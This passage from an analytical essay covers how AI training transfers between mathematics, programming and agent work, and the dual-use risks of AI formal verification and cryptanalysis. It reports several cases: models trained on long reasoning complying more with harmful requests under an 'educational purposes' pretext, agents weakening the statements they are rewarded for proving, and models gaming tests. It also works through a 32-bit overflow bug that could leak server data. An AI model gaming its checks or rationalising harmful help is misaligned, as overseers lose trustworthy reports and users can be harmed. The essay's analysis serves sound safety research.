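Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of picking *z* on the new problem before training. For each training problem *i*, the fraction is the factor by which training multiplied the probability of *z* on that problem, and *c*ᵢ measures how closely the new problem resembles it. If training doubled the use of a strategy on one problem, and *c* is 1 for that problem and 0 for all the others, the strategy's weight on the new problem also doubles. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising the weight of some strategies makes the rest less likely. The model improves at a new task if the strategies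 that training favoured work there, and gets worse if the task needs one that training suppressed.

Repairing and attacking software might both start with tracing how a user's input moves through a program. If so, rewarding that strategy during repair training would also make a model a better attacker. But the theory gives no way to tell how many strategies the two skills share. It also assumes a fixed list of strategies, but after training, 12.7% of Qwen's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may have been new, or the base model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

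### When supervised fine-tuning transfers too

Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of teaching mathematics to models and came to a more favourable view of supervised fine-tuning. They tested general reasoning on logic, science and common sense, and also on programming for the stronger models.

| Training | Effect on general reasoning |
|---|---|
| Further pretraining on mathematical text | One model improved on 6 of 8 tests, another on 4 of 8 |
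| Supervised fine-tuning on science and engineering questions | Improved on 4 of 8 tests |
| Supervised fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions | Two models each improved on 2 of 8 tests |
| Supervised fine-tuning on long mathematical solutions | The model LIMO improved on all 6 tests |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | Four models each improved on at least 3 of 4 tests |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first three involve older and weaker base models. However, one comparison isolates the effect of solution length. The model s1.1 learned from 1,000 mostly mathematical problems with long solutions, and Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite these solutions in about 419 tokens each. The base model scored 65.4% on a test of logical reasoning. Training on the long solutions raised this score to 73.9%, and training on the short versions lowered it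 to 59.6%.

A tendency to reason at length is part of what transfers. On the logic test, LIMO used an average of 2,303 tokens per answer, compared with 414 for its base model, so the improvement comes with more computation per answer.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested LIMO and found that it improved at reasoning outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues give it an index of 16.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks. Zhou and colleagues could not have seen that loss because they did not test skills such as following instructions.

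The results for LIMO and the controlled comparison do conflict on programming. LIMO improved by 8.2 points at predicting what programs do and by 1.2 points at writing them, whereas the thinking-mode copy in the controlled comparison got worse. LIMO started from a larger model that already followed instructions well, and it was trained on only 817 examples.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found another likely reason: the controlled comparison stopped too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long mathematical solutions. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but little at programming, much as in the earlier study, which used one and a half passes. With further training, scores outside mathematics typically fell, recovered and then rose above the base model's. After eight passes, the programming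 score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%.

They also trained on an equal number of programming examples, which raised the programming score to 66.9%. Mathematics practice had therefore improved programming by about 60% as much as programming practice did. Programming practice raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 14.7% to 60.3%, almost 90% of the gain from mathematics practice. These percentages are the closest this research comes to measuring how well training in one skill substitutes for training in another, but they apply to one model, one training schedule and two tests.

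Other studies also find that supervised fine-tuning can transfer well. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that with appropriate data it can match or beat reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), better and larger datasets improved transfer from supervised fine-tuning, although the model trained with reinforcement learning still did best. Using supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that a defensive project will have little spillover.

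### From mathematics and proofs to programs and agents

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes a model better at programming. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found clear improvements on programming tests after training on mathematics alone. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that training on either skill improved the other, and attributes this to better reasoning habits, such as more care with unusual cases, rather than to mathematical content in the programming problems. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics often made models worse at programming. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compared single-subject training runs, and its model scored 68.6 on programming after training only on mathematics and 70.8 after training only on programming.

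Transfer between two skills is often stronger in one direction than the other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on logic problems raised its mathematics score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did (25.7). Training on mathematics raised its logic score by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 for training on logic. The researchers suspect the model had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which almost any reinforcement learning could bring out, but had seen few logic problems of this type.

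Some of the apparent transfer to mathematics comes from learning to format answers correctly. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and gave it an ordinary mathematics test. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning, partly because the base model had not been putting its answers in the expected format. The further rise to 65% after reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer.

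Training that includes no mathematics or programming can still improve both. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, did nearly as well on mathematics and programming tests as models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. If a company would otherwise have spent the same computing power on chat training, and its model would have become about as good at programming, then choosing mathematics caused little extra progress in programming. Most transfer experiments compare the trained model with one that did not get that training, which can overstate how much extra progress the choice of training caused.

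Skill at proving mathematical theorems has helped less with proving things about software than one might expect. Li and colleagues tested four models that specialise in formal mathematical proofs on 427 tasks that require proving in Lean that a program meets its specification. The best of them solved 23.8%. A smaller model that the researchers trained for this purpose solved 62.0%, although it also used a more elaborate search procedure and more computation. They explain that each program has its own functions, which no library of known results covers, and that the proofs need different steps from those common in mathematics. Their comparison doesn't include the specialist models before their training in mathematical proof, so some skill may have transferred despite the low scores.

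Programming also differs from the many-step work of an agent, a model that uses tools to complete a task by itself. Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, have the most striking result here. They trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the share of real software problems that the model solved on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

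The model also ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and its average repair shrank from 416 added lines to 112. The researchers suggest that office work had given it practice at keeping track of a goal and checking results. But they trained one model once, and did not compare office tasks with an equal amount of software training. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had also imitated 3,000 office-task attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and some of the improvement may have come from that imitation.

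Other agent results are more modest. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), models trained in one environment improved by an average of only 3.3 to 3.4 points in environments they had not seen, and sometimes got worse. *InsightEmb* (2026) tested transfer from mathematics to agent work in a program that picks out useful advice for an agent. The version trained on mathematics chose better advice for simulated household tasks than one trained on those tasks. The agent itself had no extra training, so the result is weak evidence on whether training on mathematics makes agents more capable.

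### What the experiments do not measure

None of these experiments tested whether a model could break into a computer system, so the spillover from repair training to attacks is still unknown. They also didn't test whether a model could carry out a machine-learning research project. SWE-Bench Pro comes closest to the latter, since AI research involves a lot of software engineering, but repairing an existing program is only part of that work.

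Apart from the office-work experiment, nearly all the training runs also used small open models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Transfer might be greater or smaller in the strongest commercial models. Ren, Wang and colleagues found more transfer in stronger models. The programming gain was 17.6 points for their model with 14 billion weights, but 1.9 points for one with 8 billion. But commercial models have already been trained extensively in mathematics, programming and agent work, so they may have less left to gain from training in a related skill.

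Benchmarks usually count whether a model succeeds on its first attempt, but an attacker who can easily check whether an attack has worked may be able to make a thousand attempts. Cheng and colleagues most often found that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a model solved on the first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On one difficult planning task, however, training on mathematics raised the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. A first-attempt score could therefore overstate or understate the benefit to an attacker who can try many times.

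### Which training choices raise or lower transfer?

The quality of the training material matters a great deal. When Ren, Wang and colleagues used lower-quality mathematical solutions, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. When they used long, checked solutions to Countdown, a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target, it rose to 43.8%. Countdown teaches hardly any mathematics, so what helped was probably practice in trying an approach, checking it and going back.

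Repeating examples also helps. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples raised the programming score to 51.7%, while a single pass through 20,000 raised it to 45.4%. Much longer and more aggressive training eventually made the model worse at nearly everything, including mathematics.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents' skills transfer better when the training environment gives the model plenty of information to process and requires long plans. These features predicted transfer better than realism did. For example, practice at Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, helped more with simulated science experiments than practice in a realistic household environment did. Letting the model reason step by step during reinforcement learning preserved its skills in other areas. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning prevented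 some forgetting, but weakened transfer to subjects missing from the fine-tuning data.

The order of training can make a gain disappear. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25% on science. A model trained on science alone scored 38%, and one trained on mathematics and then science scored 41%. An unwanted skill gained in defensive training may therefore fade or grow in the next stage of training.

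Developers often train a smaller model with help from a stronger one. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examined a method in which the student model answers questions and the teacher model corrects it as it goes. Students trained only on programming or science questions generally improved at mathematics too, and the relationship between teacher and student could affect transfer more than the subject of the questions did. A developer who uses only defensive questions may therefore still pass on other skills if the teacher has them.

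Some transfer affects a model's willingness to help rather than its skill. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on long mathematical solutions complied with harmful requests more often than before, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning. A bug finder trained on long reasoning could therefore become easier to misuse, as well as better at tasks its developers never intended.

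Leaving out the long reasoning also reduced transfer to programming, from a gain of 17.6 points to 2.8. But it nearly eliminated the gain in mathematics, which fell from 51.3 points to 2.3 on AIME 2024. A defensive project that limited spillover in this way would lose most of the skill it was trying to build.

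## Is formal verification a purely defensive capability?

Bug finders are an awkward investment for differential technological development because their users can also run them on other people's software. The proofs that formal verification produces are close to harmless, since nobody can break into a hospital's systems using a proof that its software meets its specification. However, the skill of producing these proofs has other uses.

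### What a proof excludes

Suppose a hospital server holds a patient's record of *n* bytes, and a doctor's computer requests *length* bytes starting at position *start*. Without a check, an intruder could request bytes past the end of the record and receive whatever is next to it in memory, perhaps a password. So the programmer makes the server send the bytes only if *length* ≤ *n* and *start* ≤ *n* − *length*.

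The specification is that, for every record and every request, each position *p* that the server reads satisfies 0 ≤ *p* < *n*. The proof is short:

1. If the server refuses, it reads nothing, so it meets the specification.
2. If it doesn't refuse, then *start* ≤ *n* − *length*. Adding *length* to both sides gives *start* + *length* ≤ *n*.
3. The server reads positions *start* to *start* + *length* − 1. None of them is below 0, because *start* is never negative, and step 2 puts them all below *n*.

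This rules out every request that would make the server read outside the record, including requests nobody has thought of. Testing cannot rule them all out. If *start* and *length* are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible requests for each record, and trying them at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. An attacker who studies the proof learns only that these attacks will fail.

Defenders also don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can mean searching through an enormous number of candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the proof system MetaMath has a checker of only 300 lines. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again.

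The guarantee covers only what the specification states. The server could still send the right bytes to the wrong person, or meet the specification by refusing every request.

### The case for accelerating verification

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that training AI models to behave well was inadequate on its own, especially when anyone could misuse an open model. They proposed that important machines run only programs that came with a proof of meeting a safety specification. A drone or a DNA synthesiser, for example, would check the proof before acting. People would control the specifications, with help from AI, and AI systems would write the programs and proofs. Even a deceptive AI could do this work, because it cannot prove a false theorem.

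They called this the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. Even people who doubt that claim may want more verified software. The main obstacle was labour, and the standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

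AI has since taken over much of that labour. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early version of the programming agent Claude Code completed many difficult proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely autonomously.

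Galois, a verification company, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that easily produced proofs could free defenders from racing to repair one vulnerability after another. This would help the hospitals with a nine-month deployment lag, where each newly discovered bug starts another nine months of exposure. A proof rules out all bugs of a certain kind, though the hospitals would still have to install the verified version once.

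### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test of this idea so far. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on 123 libraries (reusable pieces of software) from OSS-Fuzz. This is a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a program feeds a library vast numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. The method had three steps:

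1. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Each required a compiled program to exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB.
2. Claude wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq and, where it found bugs, repaired the program.
3. Rocq's kernel, the small core that does the checking, accepted or rejected each proof.

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

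The two projects proved different things, so Claude's few weeks and seL4's 20 person-years aren't directly comparable. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires on every input. Most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash, and such a program can still give wrong answers. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, which is closer to the seL4 result, as the Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

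The no-crash proofs also assume a simplified computer, with a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, a mathematical model of Linux, and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a similar end-to-end proof for an x86 program and notes that these processors are considerably harder to model. An application may also call parts of a library that the 239 entry points never reach.

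Google DeepMind took on a more ambitious specification for a single product. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property, forward secrecy, means that an intruder who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs cover machine code for the type of processor found in most phones, but only for a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

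Despite these limits, the defensive benefit is large. Memory errors have been among the most useful flaws for attackers for decades, and Claude ruled them out at 239 entry points in less time than many hospitals take to approve an update.

### When a proof fails

Suppose the hospital's programmer had written the check the more obvious way, as *start* + *length* ≤ *n*. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer with 32-bit numbers cannot store anything above 4,294,967,295, and larger sums start again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car.

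The proof now fails at step 2, because the computer's sum may be small when the true sum is huge. Anyone investigating the failure will look for such a case. If *start* is 4,294,967,246 and *length* is 100, the computer's sum is 50, so a record of 100 bytes passes the check. The memory address wraps round too, so the server starts reading 50 bytes before the record. The person trying to prove the server safe has therefore found a request that can be used to steal data from it.

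OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML documents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a smaller case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model restate one of Anthropic's programs in a formal language. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed repairs. An attacker could search for bugs the same way in any program whose code is public.

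Failed proofs give attackers limited help because they are often false alarms. The prover may have stopped before finding a proof or lacked an assumption it needed. Attackers also have easier methods, because language models can find bugs without attempting proofs. Only defenders gain much from completing a proof, since an attacker needs just one flaw, while a maintainer wants assurance that no flaw of that kind remains. Making complete proofs easier should therefore help maintainers more than making single bugs easier to find.

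Publishing verification results can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic is releasing specifications for programs that Claude could not verify, along with proofs for programs that needed no repairs. The unproved specifications are useful to other researchers, but an attacker could also use them to decide where to look for bugs.

### Proof checkers as reward signals

A proof checker can grade a model's work during training as well as afterwards. Lean began in 2013 as a tool for verifying mathematics and software. A decade later, Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof. Another model translated a large collection of mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof practised proving or disproving them by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking each attempt. The people who built Lean and its library of theorems had therefore built much of the training environment without intending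 to. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Tools for verifying software could be even more useful to companies that train models. These companies usually grade a model's programs by running tests, but tests miss errors, and a model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. A proof covers every input. To grade programs by proof, a company needs an exact mathematical description of what each machine instruction does, and verification projects now write and publish these descriptions. Chaudhuri and colleagues released one for phone processors. With such a description, a company could have a model write a program and a proof that it works, and reward the model only if a proof checker accepted both.

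Precautions against cheating serve both security and AI training. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. In AlphaProof Code, a human guides the writing of the specification, and the system accepts a proof only if its statement matches the approved version. This check stops a careless or dishonest agent from certifying insecure code, and it would also make the reward more reliable for training.

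Every proof can also become training material. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, any of which could be an exercise for a later model. The specifications that Claude failed to prove could also serve as exercises, because a proof checker could immediately verify a solution.

The size of this effect depends mostly on what a funder's money adds. Paying to verify an insulin pump's software with existing tools gives AI companies almost nothing new, but paying for a public model of a common processor gives every company a better way to grade programs. Specialist mathematics models did poorly on Li and colleagues' software verification tasks, so skill at one kind of proof may not help much with another. Whether better proving also speeds up AI research is a separate and more important question.

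### Mathematics that weakens encryption

Encryption depends on puzzles that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve, such as recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Nobody has proved that these puzzles must be hard, so a proof that an encrypted message stays secret usually begins by assuming that one of them is. If that assumption is false, even a flawless proof gives no protection. Omohundro has acknowledged this, comparing such assumptions to extra axioms and recommending that as few as possible be relied on.

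A model that is good at proving theorems may also be good at finding faster ways to solve the puzzles. In October 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of *n* yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the exponent only by a constant factor: for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps on the hardest inputs.

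*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported at the time that Anthropic and OpenAI had both posted proofs that the hypothesis is false. There is an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that shrinks as a fraction of *n*, the number of variables, as *n* grows. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation.

The result is asymptotic. It describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, so it may have no effect at the sizes people use. For instance, an algorithm that took 2^(1000√*n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but for 256 variables it would need 2^16,000 steps, whereas trying every assignment needs only 2^256. The algorithm would be faster only above a million variables, where neither method would ever finish. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) likewise explains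 that the discovery will not speed up computers.

Deployed ciphers also survived for other reasons. The hypothesis is about the hardest inputs, while a cipher needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to find. And an algorithm that beats exponential time doesn't necessarily make a cipher insecure. Mathematicians have had such algorithms for factoring for decades, and users of RSA, a cipher that relies on factoring being hard, responded with longer keys.

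Later results came closer to real ciphers. In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems underlying post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the work. The US National Security Agency then urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption at once. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, and that government agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

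*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the algorithm Anthropic had announced, and rejects the claim that anyone has "cracked" encryption. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused this research by 7 December at the government's request. One fear among officials was that China might steal the work.

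Outsiders cannot yet tell how much sooner the secret findings have made a practical attack possible. The first post-quantum standards appeared in 2024, and Parekh notes that governments have set deadlines as late as 2035 for adopting them, a deployment lag of up to 11 years. A spy can record encrypted messages today and wait to decrypt them. Moving to the new encryption does not remove all the risk, since Anthropic's announced algorithm concerns the kind of puzzle that encryption relies on.

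The discoveries came from general mathematical ability, which companies were improving for many reasons. Nobody knows how much of that ability came from training with proof checkers, so it would be unfair to blame verification for all of this. Finding a weakness early can also be defensive, if it gives people time to replace a cipher before an enemy finds the same weakness. But even a small contribution from proof checkers could matter, because so much software depends on so few puzzles.

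### The specification gap

The benefit of a proof depends on how well the formal specification matches what people need the system to do. Any difference between the two is called the specification gap. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but a system that meets this specification could still admit a thief with a stolen password.

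AI can widen the gap when it writes the specification as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an if-then statement is true when its "if" part can never be met, so a checker would accept a proof of the translated claim.

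In another study, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. Similarly, when a model describes existing software in a formal language and proves things about that description, the description may not match the software. When researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced something very close to the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

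In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert earned their reputations through years of peer review and use, yet people still found bugs in them. AI now produces proofs far faster than reviewers can examine the definitions behind them. Some software, such as a user interface, has no formula for correctness.

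Supporters of verification have good replies to part of this. Proving things about the compiled program, as the Anthropic, DeepMind and Zellic projects do, removes the need to trust the compiler or a model's description of the code. People then have less to review. The Signal project's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Fuzz tests are also a useful source of specifications, because almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Tolmach and Klaus themselves remain enthusiastic about AI-written proofs, and recommend translating code into models mechanically and running tests that compare the two.

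These replies work best for simple properties of low-level software. For higher-level requirements, such as a hospital's rule that "only the right doctor can see this record", someone must still work out what the words mean.

The gap also makes the spillover ratio worse. A proof of the wrong property protects no one, but a model can learn just as much from finding it as from proving the right one. The bugs found along the way are still real, and a fast algorithm for a cryptographic puzzle works whether or not anyone has specified what a hospital needs.

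### Would attackers or defenders benefit sooner?

Tegmark and Omohundro expected attackers to gain too. They thought any AI with human-level general ability would be able to hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers. In an online discussion in September 2024, the week OpenAI released o1, Omohundro said he had been waiting for language models to become good at proving theorems and writing verified software, and that o1 might be the turning point. He added that the same abilities would help with cyberattacks and social manipulation, so infrastructure might need hardening earlier than many people expected. He proposed coarse protective measures first and better ones later.

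The order he feared is plausible. An attacker can use a flaw the day it is found, while the hospitals need nine months to install a fix. If better theorem proving reached both sides on the same day, attackers would benefit first, except against software verified before release.

A coarse measure can be quicker because it avoids specifications that are hard to write. Omohundro's example is a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would have to show that no one can bypass the list, but not which sequences are dangerous.

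Omohundro concludes that people should speed up verification, because attackers will have capable AI whatever the verifiers do. By early 2025, he thought even models small enough to run on a phone might be able to cause harm. In terms of the spillover model, he is claiming that investing in verification hardly changes when the danger arrives. This is convincing for ordinary software attacks, which criminals and governments already have strong reasons to pursue, but less so for encryption, where a few AI companies appear to have found weaknesses that nobody else had published.

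## Does progress in theorem proving speed up AI research?

A theorem prover that also sped up AI research would do more harm than one that only weakened some ciphers, because it could make many dangers arrive sooner. In 2026, two writers drew nearly opposite conclusions about this risk from the same rapid progress in AI mathematics.

### Kumar's argument that proofs can help safety first

Yudhister Kumar argued in May 2026 that AI mathematics gives safety researchers an unusual opportunity:

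1. By early 2027, an AI model will prove things more efficiently than almost any human expert, on almost any well-specified mathematical problem.
2. Mathematical ability is improving much faster than the ability to automate AI research.
3. For a while, then, people's ability to verify and understand AI models will grow faster than the models' ability to do AI research.
4. If alignment turns out to be hard, guarantees about a model's behaviour will be especially valuable, and cheap proofs make guarantees easier to get.

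Kumar wanted people to prepare for this period by building tools for writing specifications and setting up organisations that could turn more than $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. Hardly anyone was doing so. To support the second premise, Kumar cited the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose median dates at the time were June 2028 for an automated programmer and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. If the provers arrived in March 2027, the period would last 15 to 21 months.

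The first premise has held up well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents to produce 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

But AI companies can use mathematics too, so the argument depends on proofs helping safety more. Kumar's side of the discussion expected them to, because deep learning has advanced for some twenty years with little help from theory. A rare exception is muP, a theoretically derived rule for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. Developers can try many things and keep whatever works, but a safeguard against a catastrophic failure has to work the first time.

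One critic replied that much theory is just not useful for capabilities yet. Singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's possible settings affects what it learns, might lead to better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights. A theory that identified an operation today's models cannot perform might help someone build a model that can. Theory may also have contributed little in the past because it was slow and expensive to produce, which better provers would change.

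Other critics thought that good concepts were the scarce input. They knew of almost no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with advanced AI, and thought that stating such a problem was most of the work. This difficulty comes before the specification gap, since for many questions about minds and values nobody knows what to specify. Kumar largely agreed, but expected easier proofs to help here too, because a researcher could quickly test what a proposed definition implies. Some questions, such as how to break a neural network down into understandable circuits, seemed close enough to mathematics for this to work.

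That is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the claim that safety benefits more. Someone with a half-formed theory of how to train better models could test definitions just as quickly.

Some supporters of theorem proving once expected little spillover for a different reason. They thought of provers as narrow systems, closer to the Go-playing program AlphaGo than to something that had read and understood all of mathematics, and said they would be less optimistic if that changed. It has since changed, as the Claude models that now write very long Lean proofs also write ordinary software.

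### Patel's argument that AI research will follow mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The main steps are:

1. AI has made its mathematical discoveries mostly on well-scoped problems, by searching persistently and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.
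2. Settling such problems is only part of what mathematicians want. They care more about new concepts, such as group theory.
3. AI companies have the opposite priorities. They mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, whatever the theory.
4. AI research should therefore reward the kind of work that AI already does well even more than mathematics does.

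Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields of mathematics. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, so perhaps it can also improve AI without them.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Others had already seen that attention, a way for a model to pass information between distant parts of a text, would help with long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel, so a persistent searcher might have put the pieces together sooner. But we know which pieces mattered only in hindsight, and somebody searching in 2015 would have had to test a great many combinations that led nowhere.

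In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers several critics, including one who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that it only has to become very good at AI research, because better AI research would then improve its other skills.

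A stronger objection, from Cindy Wu, is that a researcher can improve a score only after somebody has defined a good one, and that most of the work is making a vague goal measurable in a way that a model cannot game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on one measure also tend to help on other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and debugged the first reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

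Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the production of data. Patel cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pretraining than design did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field.

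These replies are convincing for pretraining, where the measure is simple. They are less convincing for reinforcement learning, where someone has to design the tasks and rewards. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning, but the error in predicting text does not depend on that stage.

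Kumar and Patel both think deep learning has needed little theory. Kumar infers that theorems will not help AI companies much, while Patel infers that AI can improve AI without them. Both could be right if the theorems themselves do little to advance AI research but the persistence and skill that produce them are also useful there. They would then disagree mostly about how soon skill at AI research follows skill at mathematics, and whether anyone can train a good prover without also training a good AI researcher.

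### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

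Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

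Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published scores also fit other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 and continued since) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants then. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, so it may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later.

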